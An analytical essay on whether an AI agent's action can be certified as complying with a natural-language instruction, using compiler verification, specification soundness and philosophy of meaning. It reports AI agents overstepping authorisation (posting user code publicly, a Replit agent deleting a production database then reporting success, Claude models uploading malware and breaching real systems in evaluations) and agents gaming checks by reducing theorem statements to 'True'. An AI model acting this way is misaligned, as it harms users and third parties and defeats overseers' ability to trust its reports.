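# Can it be certified that an action preserves the meaning of an instruction?

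## What a certificate of preserved meaning would have to show

Software agents built on large language models follow instructions in ordinary language by using tools to edit files, send messages and change database records. The *instruction* is what the user says, read in its context. The *action* is what the system then does, including its side effects. The *acceptable set* is everything the system might do that the user would accept as doing what the instruction meant, and an action *complies* with the instruction when it belongs to that set. The question is whether anyone can certify compliance, so that a third party could check it without relying on the agent's own account.

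For a long time the user made this check by eye. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) recalls that the first AI coding assistants suggested a line or a small block, which the developer read before accepting it. Agents now write, test and debug whole features, and many users accept the result with little or no review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated check would by default replace the user's approval of each step the coding agent takes. Users had been approving 97% of the permission prompts. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the testers caught it 13.6% of the time. Approval by click therefore looks like a weak safeguard, although Anthropic has an interest in that result and testers in a practice environment may take less care than people working on their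 own code.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 286 tasks and found that the agent did something the user had not authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. In one task, the user let the agent consult a forum about a programming error. The agent posted the user's code there in a reply, then reported the correct fix, so a test of task completion alone would have passed it. The tasks were based on 44 documented cases of overstepping, so the rate reflects situations where overstepping is likely more than it reflects ordinary use. Users may also miss the worst cases. The 73 experienced users surveyed in *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) considered the failures they rated most severe the hardest to notice.

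### The parts of a certificate

A certificate is a claim with a stated scope, stated assumptions and evidence that a third party can check. The claim is what a reader may rely on, for instance that an agent deleted only accounts marked as tests. The evidence might be a proof, a set of test results or a signature. The scope is the inputs, software versions and dates for which the claim holds, and the assumptions are whatever the checker takes on trust.

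The checker, a person or a program, decides whether the evidence supports the claim. It must be independent enough of the producer to catch the producer's mistakes. Framatome supplies software that shuts down nuclear reactors. Its program for verifying generated code must not share source code with the program that generates it, because a fault common to both could hide an error (Berard and Kreckel, 2026, *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform*).

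Several recent designs attach certificates to the actions of agents. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes an "intent certificate" that contains a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the request, the user and session behind it, the kinds of intent it allows and denies, bounds on resources and effects, a confidence score, an expiry time, the origin of the classifier involved, and the versions of the policy and tool list in force. To be valid, a certificate must match the request, the session and the versions, and it must be neither expired nor revoked. A valid certificate can still list the wrong kinds of intent, so the design compares it with a second, independently written statement of what the request permits, which someone has to supply.

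*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes that selected actions, such as booking a flight or approving an invoice, carry a compact certificate that they meet a *formal specification*, which states the allowed behaviours in a language with exact rules of meaning. The certificate would not show that the specification matches what the user asked for, so that needs separate evidence.

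### CompCert, where the proof exists

Preservation of meaning can be proved for a compiler, which translates a program from a language people write, such as C, into the assembly code of a particular processor. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves what the program does.

Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, builds up the statement of the theorem in steps. Let S be the source program and C the compiled one, and write S ⇓ B when S can run with observable behaviour B. A behaviour records whether and how the program ends, together with all its inputs and outputs. CompCert's *Context and motivations* leaves out running time and memory use. The most obvious definition of preservation is that the two programs have exactly the same behaviours:

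∀B, S ⇓ B ⟺ C ⇓ B

This asks too much. The C language leaves open the order in which a program evaluates parts of some expressions, so one source program can have several legitimate behaviours, and the compiler has to settle on one. A compiler may also drop a division by zero whose result nobody uses, and then the compiled program survives where the source program would have crashed. Leroy therefore weakens the condition:

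S safe ⟹ (∀B, C ⇓ B ⟹ S ⇓ B)

Here "safe" means that S never performs an undefined operation such as dividing by zero. If S is safe, anything the compiled program does is something the source program could have done. Where each program has only one possible behaviour for given inputs, an equivalent condition is easier to prove, and the theorem about the whole compiler, Comp, becomes:

∀S, C, B ∉ Wrong, Comp(S) = OK(C) ∧ S ⇓ B ⟹ C ⇓ B

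Under the theorem, if the compiler accepts S and returns C, and S runs with behaviour B without going wrong, then C also runs with behaviour B. The compiler may also reject S, so a compiler that rejects every program would satisfy the theorem but be useless, as Leroy remarks. An agent that declines every request would likewise be safe but useless.

A corollary of the theorem is closer to the case of instructions. Let Spec be a set of acceptable behaviours. If every behaviour of the source program S lies in Spec, then so does every behaviour of the compiled program C. Preserving a specification is a weaker requirement than preserving a program's behaviour. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) gives an example in which the specification is "print a prime number", the source program prints 7 and the compiled program prints 11. The compiler has changed the behaviour but still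 met the specification. Most instructions also allow more than one acceptable behaviour. Someone who asks an agent to delete three accounts, for instance, seldom cares about the order. But the corollary applies only if Spec is an exact set, written down before the proof begins.

All of this depends on both languages having a formal semantics, a mathematical relation between programs and their possible behaviours. Given one for C and one for assembly code, the claim that the compiled code behaves as the source does becomes a mathematical statement that someone can prove. For each stage of compilation, the proof defines a relation between the states of the original program and those of its translation. It then shows that every step of the original corresponds to steps of the translation that have the same inputs and outputs and preserve the relation. Because preservation of meaning is transitive,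 the proofs for each stage combine into one for the whole compiler.

The proof covers less than "from C to the machine". It starts from a program that other software has already parsed and type-checked, and it stops before the assembler and linker. Leroy calls the formal semantics perhaps the most delicate assumption, because someone has to make sure that it agrees with the C standard, which is written in English. He thinks expert review and testing can give reasonable confidence that it does, but no formal guarantee. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) lists some places where CompCert interpreted C differently from the usual reading. In one case, a line of code declared two arrays, the second taking its size from the first. CompCert took the size from an older array with the same name as the first, and made the second array three bytes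 long instead of the four the standard requires. An error like this doesn't invalidate the proof, because the theorem starts from the program as CompCert has read it.

A translation can also pass its checks after losing the claims it was meant to preserve. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompCert4Lean*, used AI agents to translate CompCert from one proof assistant, Rocq, to another, Lean. The first audit of the translated definitions found that the agents had reduced 1,091 theorem statements to "True", which is trivial to prove. The software had still built without errors. Reviewers found the problem by comparing the new statements with the old, and the team repaired the statements before rebuilding the proofs.

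### From intention to effect

An instruction to an agent also passes through several stages before it has an effect. Suppose on 10 March 2026 a manager writes to an agent: "Delete the test accounts we created last month." The manager has something in mind and puts it into words. The agent interprets the words, and it or another program may turn that interpretation into a formal specification. The specification leads to a plan, the plan to an action, and the action to an effect.

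| Link | In the manager's case | Formal object at both ends? |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to words | What the manager wants gone; the sentence | No |
| Words to interpretation | The sentence; one reading of "test", "we" and "last month" | No |
| Interpretation to specification | That reading; a condition on database fields | Only the specification |
| Specification to plan | The condition; a list of delete commands | Yes |
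| Plan to action | The list; the commands the system runs | Yes, if the tools have exact descriptions |
| Action to effect | The commands; what becomes of the records and the people who use them | In part |

A program can compute a hash of an instruction's text, but the hash identifies only the wording, not the meaning. A program can also inspect the database after a deletion, but it has no formal description of a customer who can no longer log in as a result.

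A proof like CompCert's suits the steps from specification to action. Framatome's toolchain starts a little above C, with a diagram of connected function blocks that its engineers draw. A generator turns the diagram into C code, an independent verifier checks every block and connection against the diagram, and CompCert compiles the result. The formal chain begins only after the engineers have drawn the diagram.

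For agents, *RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026) tries to start from the instruction itself. Its motivating case is an agent from the company Replit that deleted a user's production database in July 2025, although the user had forbidden destructive changes without permission, and then reported success. In *RefineAct*, a language model, F, translates the instruction, nl, into a goal and a set of constraints, F(nl), in the logic language Prolog. A plan is correct if it reaches the goal and every constraint holds in every state along the way. The system cut the failure rate on 144 benchmark tasks from 77% to 39%, which is a good reason to want such specifications. But a plan that is correct with respect to F(nl) can still violate the instruction if F misread it. An interpreter rejects badly formed Prolog and has the model try again, but it would accept a well-formed misreading.

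### Six accounts and four readings

Suppose the manager's company has these accounts.

| Account | Name | Test flag | Created | Created by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | test-anna | yes | 3 February | the team |
| A2 | test-ben | yes | 20 February | the team |
| A3 | test-cara | yes | 5 March | the team |
| A4 | Contest Ltd | no | 12 February | a customer |
| A5 | qa-dan | yes | 15 February | a contractor |
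| A6 | Miller | no | 14 January | a customer |

"Last month" can mean the calendar month of February or the 30 days before the message, starting on 8 February. "We" may or may not include a contractor. "Test accounts" most naturally means accounts with the test flag, but a carelessly written program might search account names for the letters "test" and also match "Contest".

| Reading | Condition for deletion | Accounts deleted |
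|---|---|---|
| Calendar month | flag set, created 1–28 February | A1, A2, A5 |
| Last 30 days | flag set, created 8 February–10 March | A2, A3, A5 |
| Calendar month, team only | flag set, created 1–28 February by the team | A1, A2 |
| Letters in the name | name contains "test", created 1–28 February | A1, A2, A4 |

Only A2 appears in every row. A sensible colleague might choose any of the first three readings, but the fourth deletes a customer, Contest Ltd. All four conditions are exact, so for each one a program could prove that a plan deletes the listed accounts and no others. An agent using the fourth could therefore delete Contest Ltd and still prove that it had followed its specification.

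A fixed rule would catch that error. In a similar case in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026), a user tells an agent to delete drafts older than 30 days. The agent proposes deleting a design document that belongs to the team, and the checker blocks the step because deletion requires the user to own the document. A rule that only flagged accounts may be removed would protect Contest Ltd in the same way. It would not help with A1, A3 and A5, which are all flagged. Whether they should be removed depends on what the manager meant by "last month" and "we", and for that, as Lahiri writes of specifications in general, there is no oracle other than the user.

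## Equivalence, synonymy and compliance

Asking the user settles little until it is clear what the user has to decide. "Does this action mean the same as my instruction?" is a poor question, because an action is an event, and events don't have meanings in the way sentences do. Sentences can be synonymous. *Imperatives, Logic of* (Vranas 2010) gives the example of the English "Enter" and the French "Entrez", which can express the same prescription. Programs can be equivalent if they behave the same way on the same inputs. Removing three rows from a database is neither a sentence nor a program, but it can fulfil the manager's instruction or fail to, so a certificate has to be about whether the action fulfils the instruction.

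The philosopher John Searle described the difference between statements and orders as one of direction of fit. If an agent reports that the test accounts are gone while they are still in the database, the report is wrong and the agent should correct it. If the manager orders the agent to delete them and they are still there, nothing is wrong with the order, and the agent has work left to do. Both have what Searle called conditions of satisfaction, but with an order, the world has to change to match the words. Someone therefore has to set the standard for compliance before the agent acts, because an agent that can rewrite its statement of the task afterwards can always make the statement match what it did.

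Philosophers of language disagree about how such conditions relate to the meaning of an imperative sentence. Charlow's *The Meaning of Imperatives* surveys views that range from identifying the meaning with a truth condition to using no truth conditions at all. In *Imperatives in dynamic pragmatics*, Roberts (2023) takes the content of an imperative clause to be its "realization conditions". Certification does not have to settle this dispute, because it needs only the ordinary difference between doing what someone asked and not doing it.

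### What fulfilment involves

On Vranas's account, a conditional instruction has three possible outcomes. Someone told "If it rains, run" satisfies the instruction by running in the rain, violates it by standing still in the rain, and avoids it if the day stays dry. (Some philosophers would count the dry day as satisfaction.) An agent told to "delete the accounts if the backup has finished" does nothing wrong by leaving them alone when the backup fails. But logging only "complied" would mislead a manager who assumes that the accounts are gone, so a certificate should record whether the agent satisfied the instruction or avoided it.

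Motive can matter too. If you leave the room because you want to, without hearing the order "Get out", you have arguably satisfied the order without obeying it. Vranas prefers to say that the sentence can express two prescriptions, one that you satisfy by leaving for any reason and another that you satisfy only by leaving because of the order. The same distinction applies to agents. If a nightly clean-up removes the test accounts before the agent reaches them, most managers would be content. But a court that ordered a company to erase records might want proof that the company acted on the order.

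Charles Hamblin's book *Imperatives* (1987) contains a model rich enough to express such differences. *A Formal Characterisation of Hamblin's Action-State Semantics* (Reed and Norman, 2007) summarises it. In the model, a world is a series of states connected by events, which are either deeds, performed by particular agents, or happenings, performed by nobody. Hamblin thought that a model with only states or only events could not represent imperatives adequately. "Let there be no light in the room", an example of Vranas's, concerns a state, which a power cut would bring about, whereas "Someone turn off the light" requires a deed. An agent can reach the right state by a procedure the user would have refused, so an account of what the agent did has to include the procedure as well as the final state.

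Hamblin also defined what it takes for a way of acting to guarantee fulfilment. A strategy q assigns the agent a deed for every course that events might have taken so far. Let W(x, q) be all the worlds in which agent x performs the deeds that q assigns, and W(i) all the worlds in which the imperative i is satisfied. Then q is a strategy for satisfying i when

W(x, q) ⊆ W(i)

so that the agent fulfils i by following q, whatever other people do and whatever else happens. This is a much stronger claim than that one finished action fulfilled i, which concerns only the world that came about. An agent that deletes the right accounts by luck has satisfied the instruction "extensionally", in Hamblin's term. For "wholehearted" satisfaction the agent must, at every moment after the order, hold a set of strategies that would each fulfil it, and act within that set. A certificate for yesterday's deletion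 can do with the extensional kind. One that lets an agent loose on a database for the coming month needs something nearer to the wholehearted kind.

### Sound and complete specifications

Write i for an instruction in its context, ⟦i⟧ for its acceptable set and a for an action with its side effects. Compliance is then membership:

a complies with i ⟺ a ∈ ⟦i⟧

Now let φ be a formal specification and ⟦φ⟧ the set of behaviours it allows. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, define two ways in which φ can be right:

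φ is sound for i ⟺ ⟦φ⟧ ⊆ ⟦i⟧

φ is complete for i ⟺ ⟦i⟧ ⊆ ⟦φ⟧

A sound specification allows nothing that the user would refuse, and a complete one allows everything that the user would accept. A specification with both properties is correct, meaning that the set it allows equals ⟦i⟧, the set the user would accept. No program can check that equality, as Dai and colleagues note, because only the user knows ⟦i⟧.

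A puzzle about imperatives shows how the two differ. In 1941 Alf Ross asked whether "Post the letter" implies "Post the letter or burn it". Anyone who does what the first sentence requires has also done what the second requires, yet the inference looks absurd. Vranas thinks the conflict of intuitions about its validity cannot be resolved. For certification, it is enough to know which instruction's set of compliant actions includes the other's. As a specification of "Post the letter", "post it or burn it" is complete but unsound, because an agent that burned the letter would pass. "Post it by registered mail before noon" is sound, if the sender has no objection to registered mail, but incomplete, because it excludes posting the letter with an ordinary stamp.

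Dai and colleagues give a programming example in which the task is to find the last position in a list at which a number is smaller than the one before it, or to return −1 if there is no such position. The formula that a language model wrote most often accepts every right answer, but it also accepts −1 for every list. On the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, the right answer is 1, counting positions from zero. A faulty program that stops its search one position early returns −1, which the formula accepts. Another formula requires a position where the numbers fall. It never accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects −1 for a list that only rises, where −1 is the right answer.

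Lahiri uses "sound" and "complete" the other way round, calling a specification sound if it doesn't reject valid programs and complete if it rejects incorrect ones. In one of Lahiri's examples, a specification for finding the elements that two lists have in common requires every element of the result to appear in both lists and forbids repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. Lahiri calls this specification sound but incomplete, while by the definitions above it is complete but unsound. If a certificate called it "sound" in Lahiri's sense, a reader who assumed the other convention would wrongly conclude that it rejects incorrect programs.

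### What one certified action needs

From the definition of soundness it follows at once that

a ∈ ⟦φ⟧ and ⟦φ⟧ ⊆ ⟦i⟧ ⟹ a ∈ ⟦i⟧

If the specification is sound and the action satisfies it, the action complies. The specification need not be complete, so certifying one action does not require a formal equivalent of the instruction. A narrow specification is enough, and it is usually easier to judge. The manager may be sure that deleting the account test-ben and changing nothing else is fine, without being able to describe every acceptable clean-up of the database.

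The implication does not remove the hard part of the problem. If φ allows only one action, asking whether φ is sound is the same as asking whether the user accepts that action, which was the original question. The implication is useful when φ is moderately broad, because a person can review φ once and a program can then check many actions against it.

An incomplete specification has a different cost, which is that it rejects good actions. The agent stops, or asks again, and a user who gets too many needless questions may stop reading them. Completeness also becomes essential when the charge is that an agent did wrong:

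a ∉ ⟦φ⟧ and ⟦i⟧ ⊆ ⟦φ⟧ ⟹ a ∉ ⟦i⟧

Proving that an action violated an instruction requires a specification that allows every acceptable action. If a monitor's specification is sound but incomplete, it allows only acceptable actions but not all of them. The monitor can then show that an agent complied, but an alarm alone doesn't prove a violation.

Soundness is sometimes within reach even when nobody knows which reading of an instruction is the right one. Let r₁ to rₙ be the candidate readings. If the user's own reading is among them, then

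⟦r₁⟧ ∩ … ∩ ⟦rₙ⟧ ⊆ ⟦i⟧

and any action that is acceptable on every reading complies. In the example of the test accounts, the three defensible readings gave different lists for deletion, with only A2 on all of them. Each reading combines a request, to delete every account on its list, with a limit, to delete no others. The limits are compatible: an agent that deletes A2 and stops has respected all three. The requests are not compatible with the limits. To carry out every request the agent would have to delete A1, A2, A3 and A5, which exceeds each of the three lists. So "the agent deleted nothing unauthorised" can be certified before anyone has asked the manager a question, and "the agent deleted them all" cannot. An agent that deleted nothing would earn the same certificate.

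How much the readings share depends on the task. Lahiri discusses the request to "remove duplicates" from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a programmer might keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or drop every number that occurs more than once and return 1, 3, 4. No output satisfies both readings, so a program can only ask the user which one they want. For a list without repeats, the readings agree. The method can also fail if the list of readings omits the intended one. If by "test accounts" the manager meant the ones set up for a particular trial, and A2 was not among them, even the cautious deletion was wrong. The certificate therefore has to state the assumption that the list of readings includes the intended one.

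### Literal meaning and unstated limits

An agent that wipes the whole database has literally followed the manager's instruction to delete the test accounts from last month. The instruction doesn't include the word "only", but people infer it, and Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975) explains how. Grice held that listeners assume a speaker is cooperative and, in particular, gives as much information as the purpose requires and no more. They combine this assumption with what the speaker said to work out what the speaker must have meant beyond the words, which Grice called an implicature. A manager who wanted every account deleted would have had no reason to mention tests or last month, so mentioning them implies that the other accounts should stay.

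Grice applied the same expectation to actions. Someone who is mending a car and needs four screws expects the helper to hand over four, not two or six.

A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradiction, but not what a sentence literally states. The manager could add "and the rest too, if they're in your way". A specification derived from the wording alone will therefore tend to be unsound, because it leaves out limits that the speaker implied. It will sometimes be incomplete as well. If a traveller asks for "the nine o'clock flight" and the flight leaves at 9:05, an agent that books it has done what the traveller meant, although no flight fits the words. The actions that fit the literal reading overlap with the acceptable ones, but neither set need contain the other, so proving that an action matches the literal reading does not by itself show whether it complies.

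Side effects make the unstated part larger. Deleting test-ben might also remove a file that the account owned, or send a notice to a mailing list. Even a careful author may be unable to list such exceptions beforehand. In the third part of *Compliance and Command*, the philosopher Kit Fine considers the advice "if it rains, take an umbrella", which the speaker need not mean for a day of rain and strong wind. The advice holds if there are no countervailing circumstances, and Fine argues that one usually cannot set out in advance all the circumstances in which it holds.

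A specification that lists forbidden effects will for that reason miss some. It is safer to list the permitted effects, such as removing these rows and writing to this log, and forbid everything else. Such a list will be incomplete, blocking harmless steps that nobody thought of, but it is more likely to be sound. It still can't account for circumstances that make a permitted effect wrong. If an auditor asked that morning for all of February's accounts to be kept, deleting A2 is a mistake, even though A2 was on every list. The claim of soundness depends on the assumption that nothing like this has happened.

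### When the instruction rests on a falsehood

"Kiss Paul's sister", another of Vranas's examples, arguably presupposes that Paul has a sister. If he doesn't, the sensible response is to check with whoever gave the order rather than kiss somebody else's sister.

Anthropic's 2026 tests of its models' hacking skills had a false presupposition of this sort. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during these tests. Each test gave the model a fictional scenario and a target machine from which to retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. No prompt named the systems that were in scope. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malware to PyPI, a public site that supplies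 most of the Python software people install. Fifteen outside systems ran the malware, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

Did the model do what the instruction meant? By the wording alone, it arguably did, since the prompts set no limits on where to look. One could also read the presupposition as a hidden condition, "if everything you can reach is simulated, attack it". With the condition false, the instruction would be avoided, in Vranas's sense, and no attack could violate it. Both answers are hard to accept. The acceptable set consists of what the people who gave the instruction would accept, and they would not have accepted an attack on a stranger's database. A specification such as "use any route to the hidden information" was sound only conditionally. With P for "nothing outside the exercise is reachable",

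P ⟹ ⟦φ⟧ ⊆ ⟦i⟧

P was false, so satisfying φ was no evidence of compliance.

Fine distinguishes conditions as they are from conditions as the agent knows them, and one might judge the models by what they believed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) leaned that way, attributing the incidents mainly to a faulty set-up and a false, arguably reasonable, belief that the targets were simulated. In September the company withdrew much of this, conceding that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. When researchers showed outputs from the run to separate copies of Mythos 5, one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the run itself, the model had clearly recognised an output as a sign of a real system only three times, and Anthropic now describes the model's reasoning as biased.

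The researchers also replayed the run from a point just before the model committed to the upload, adding evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test environment in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. Anthropic ran these experiments on its own model, and other language models did part of the scoring. Even so, the results count strongly against accepting an agent's account of its situation as evidence for P. A technician could have tested P directly before the exercise by trying to open an outside connection.

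Stating the limits in the instruction can help, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep to them. In July, Anthropic thought it likely that a clear statement of scope would have kept the models off the internet. Researchers later inserted a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40% when three of its own turns had followed the reminder. A reminder during an attack is a harder test than a limit set at the start, so the July judgement may still be right. Even so, a limit in the prompt is part of the instruction, and showing that the agent kept to it requires separate evidence.

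The evaluation partner gave Claude Opus 4.7 an invented target company whose name also belonged to a real one. The model found the real company online, recognised that it was real, and attacked it anyway, assuming that a reachable company with the right name must be part of the exercise. The name in the prompt fitted both companies, but the evaluators had meant the invented one.

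## Whether an instruction has a determinate meaning

If we say that the evaluators meant the invented company, we assume there was a fact about what they meant. The definitions of soundness and completeness rely on the same assumption, because they compare a specification with ⟦i⟧, the set of behaviours the user would accept, and so treat every instruction as having exactly one such set. According to a well-known line of argument in the philosophy of language, there are no such facts. Applied to certification, the argument has three premises.

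1. To certify that an action did what an instruction meant, there has to be a fact about what the instruction meant.
2. The facts about how the speaker uses words and behaves fit more than one meaning.
3. Nothing else settles which of those meanings is the right one.

If all three are true, there is nothing to certify, and better evidence wouldn't help because there would be nothing further to know.

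### Quine's field linguist

W. V. O. Quine argued for the second premise in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has ever translated. A rabbit runs past, someone says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. To test the guess, the linguist asks "Gavagai?" in different situations and notes whether people answer "Evet" or "Yok". The linguist also has to work out which of these means "yes", by repeating people's own remarks to them and seeing which word they give back. Quine defined the stimulus meaning of a sentence as the stimulations that would prompt a speaker to assent to it, together with those that would prompt dissent. If "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" match in stimulus meaning, the linguist has a good translation of the whole sentence. Quine accepted that such a translation is an ordinary hypothesis, which can be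 right or wrong.

Quine's doubts concerned the word "gavagai" inside the sentence. Wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of a rabbit, and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, so the same answers support "rabbit", "rabbit part" and "rabbit stage". Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at one of these points at the others. The linguist could point to the ear and then the foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But the words he translates as "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as", and then the answer "Evet" ("yes") fits both translations. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to strengthen this kind of test, while Christopher Hookway defended Quine by arguing that a translator can always adjust the translations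 of other words to fit the answers.

This argument poses little problem for instructions, because a word's reference can be indeterminate while the actions that would comply stay the same. Suppose a villager asks the linguist to bring a gavagai. A linguist who brings a live rabbit also brings its undetached parts and its present stage, so one action satisfies the request on every translation. If the villager asks for two, a translator who prefers "rabbit part" must also adjust the counting words to fit what villagers say about pairs of rabbits, and satisfying the adjusted request still takes two rabbits.

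Quine's broader argument does apply to whole sentences. Two scientific theories can agree on every possible observation but differ about things nobody observes. Two translators who both believe theory A could therefore credit the villagers with different theories, one choosing A and the other choosing B, a stranger theory that agrees with A on all observations. Nothing in the villagers' behaviour would favour either translator, yet the same sentence may be true in one translation and false in the other. Quine added that the more firmly a sentence is tied to what people can see and hear, the less its translations can diverge. "Rabbit" is at one end of this scale and "Neutrinos lack mass" is at the other. An order to shut a gate is close to the "Rabbit" end, and an order to act in the spirit of an agreement is much further away, so even on Quine's view some instructions are safer to certify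 than others.

Quine's *Word and Object* claims that conflicting translations can fit all the observable data and that no fact makes one of them correct. *On How to Avoid the Indeterminacy of Translation* (2005) separates these two claims. The linguist Noam Chomsky thought the first was true but unremarkable, because every theory goes beyond its data and nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine replied that Chomsky had missed a difference between physics and translation. He held that choosing a physical theory settles what the facts are, but rival translations remain even when the whole truth about nature is fixed. He also thought that if the physical facts don't determine the facts about a subject, there are none, so he concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right.

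This reply is an argument for the third premise, and it depends on which physical facts count. Quine counted people's dispositions to verbal behaviour. A bilingual person matches the sentences of two languages in one way rather than another, and presumably something in the brain explains why. Quine granted this, but answered that a second bilingual could match them differently and still have the same speech dispositions within each language. This will persuade only those who already agree that every difference in meaning must show in behaviour. Simon Blackburn and John Searle also objected that if indeterminacy extends to one's own language, speakers don't know what they mean.

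### Kripke's adder

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) sets no such limit on which facts count. Kripke took his argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later writings about following rules, though he warned that Wittgenstein might not have approved of his version. The argument bears directly on instructions because, as *Rule Following* points out, Wittgenstein's examples of rules include requests and orders.

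Suppose that someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Asked for 68 + 57, this person answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" the person has always meant a different function, "quus", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* writes as

x ⊕ y = x + y, if x, y < 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

Every answer the person has given fits both functions. If the person meant quus, the answer consistent with past usage is 5. The sceptic admits that it is wild to suggest the person meant quus, but asks which fact about the person makes the suggestion false. The sceptic allows any fact about the person's mind or behaviour to count, and grants perfect memory of it.

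Any explanation of a rule is itself open to a deviant reading. Suppose the person had learned to add x and y by counting x marbles into one heap and y into another, then pushing the heaps together and counting them all. Perhaps by "count" the person meant "quount", which agrees with counting only for small heaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) applies the puzzle to a plan. When Glenn says "Let's write a fugue!", what makes his words express a plan for a fugue, and not a plan for a fugue until some future date and for a novel after it?

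The most widely discussed reply appeals to dispositions. A glass is fragile even if it never breaks, because it would break if struck. Similarly, a person means addition by "plus" if they would give the sum when asked. Kripke had three objections. First, human dispositions are finite. A person would give no answer for numbers too long to take in during a lifetime, so their dispositions fit addition no better than a function that differs from it only for those numbers. Second, people are disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 when asked for 19 + 19, and if dispositions fix meaning, 28 is the correct value of the function they mean by "plus". Third, the meaning of "plus" determines what a person ought to answer, which can't be read off from what they will answer.

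Blackburn replied to the first objection that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Paul Boghossian answered that the glass would still be the same kind of object on arrival, whereas a person who could add the largest numbers would need something like a brain the size of the universe. To account for mistakes, Jared Warren proposed in 2020 counting only stable dispositions in normal conditions, when the person is sober, rested and clear-headed. His critics object that someone in these conditions could still mean quus and keep wrongly giving the sum. A dispositionalist could fairly reply that this begs the question, because if meaning consists in the disposition, there is no separate fact that could make the answers wrong.

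These objections matter for certification because the acceptable set is defined by a disposition, namely what the user would accept. Finitude is no great problem with only six accounts to consider, but mistakes are more serious. A manager who misreads the list might accept the deletion of Contest Ltd, so "would accept" has to mean something like "would accept when attentive and properly informed". Kripke thought that such ideal conditions lead to a dilemma. If we describe them without mentioning what the person means, we can't tell what the person would do in them. If we describe them as conditions in which people carry out their intentions, we assume what we were trying to explain. This circularity defeats a theory that tries to explain meaning in terms of something else, but a certifier doesn't need to explain meaning. The certifier can assume that the manager understands the word "delete"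 and check that the manager read the list.

The third premise also has to rule out that meaning addition is a basic state of mind, one that consists in nothing else. Kripke called this proposal desperate because it leaves it a mystery how a finite mind could be in a state that settles infinitely many cases. Colin McGinn replied that the sceptic had assumed without argument that facts about meaning must reduce to facts of another kind. McGinn seems right, since a state can be hard to explain and still exist, and this assumption is the weakest point in the argument for impossibility. But his reply gives a certifier no way to find out which state the speaker was in.

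### Agreement and charity

Kripke, answering on Wittgenstein's behalf, accepted that no fact about a speaker constitutes meaning, but denied that words are therefore meaningless. On his account, people are entitled to say that someone means addition by "plus" when the person's answers agree with theirs often enough and the mistakes are not bizarre. In one of his examples, the instruction is a slip marked "five red apples". A customer hands it to a grocer, who counts aloud to five and hands over an apple at each number. Because the two consistently apply the words in the same way, each can say what the other means and rely on it the next time.

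Blackburn observed that a community's dispositions are finite too, so its members' answers fit both addition and some function that differs from it for numbers none of them will ever reach. Crispin Wright (1984) likewise holds that the community does no better than a solitary speaker as far as objective meaning is concerned. These arguments defeat the view that the community supplies the missing fact. Kripke claimed only that people may properly assert something under certain conditions. Boghossian argued that even this is unstable, because it implies that a rule governs the assertion, and the sceptic has just denied that there are facts about which rule anyone follows.

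Donald Davidson, Quine's student, accepted a good deal of indeterminacy without concluding that there are no facts about meaning. Like Quine, he imagined an interpreter faced with an unknown language. Which sentences people hold true depends on both what their words mean and what they believe, so the interpreter must infer both from the same evidence. Under Davidson's principle of charity, the interpreter chooses the combination of meanings and beliefs that makes the speaker most intelligible. If people say "Es regnet" when it is raining, the interpreter assumes they believe it is raining and takes the sentence to mean that.

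Sometimes more than one combination of meaning and belief fits what a speaker says. Suppose a woman calls emeralds "blue". An interpreter can take her to mean green by "blue" and to be right about emeralds, or to mean blue and be wrong about them. Davidson thought that no fact determines which interpretation is correct, and he compared the choice to that between Fahrenheit and centigrade. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he did not think this made meaning any less real, just as having two scales does not make temperature less real.

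The comparison applies well to orders. Suppose an emerald and a sapphire are on a table, and the woman, who would call only the emerald "blue", says "Hand me the blue stone." On the first interpretation, she is asking for the emerald. On the second, she is asking for a blue stone and believes the emerald is blue, so she still expects the emerald. A listener goes wrong only by taking the meaning from the second interpretation but forgetting the false belief that goes with it. That is like reading a number off one scale and giving it the other scale's unit. Certifying that she got the stone she wanted doesn't require deciding whether her vocabulary or her eyesight is unusual.

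### Exact sameness of meaning

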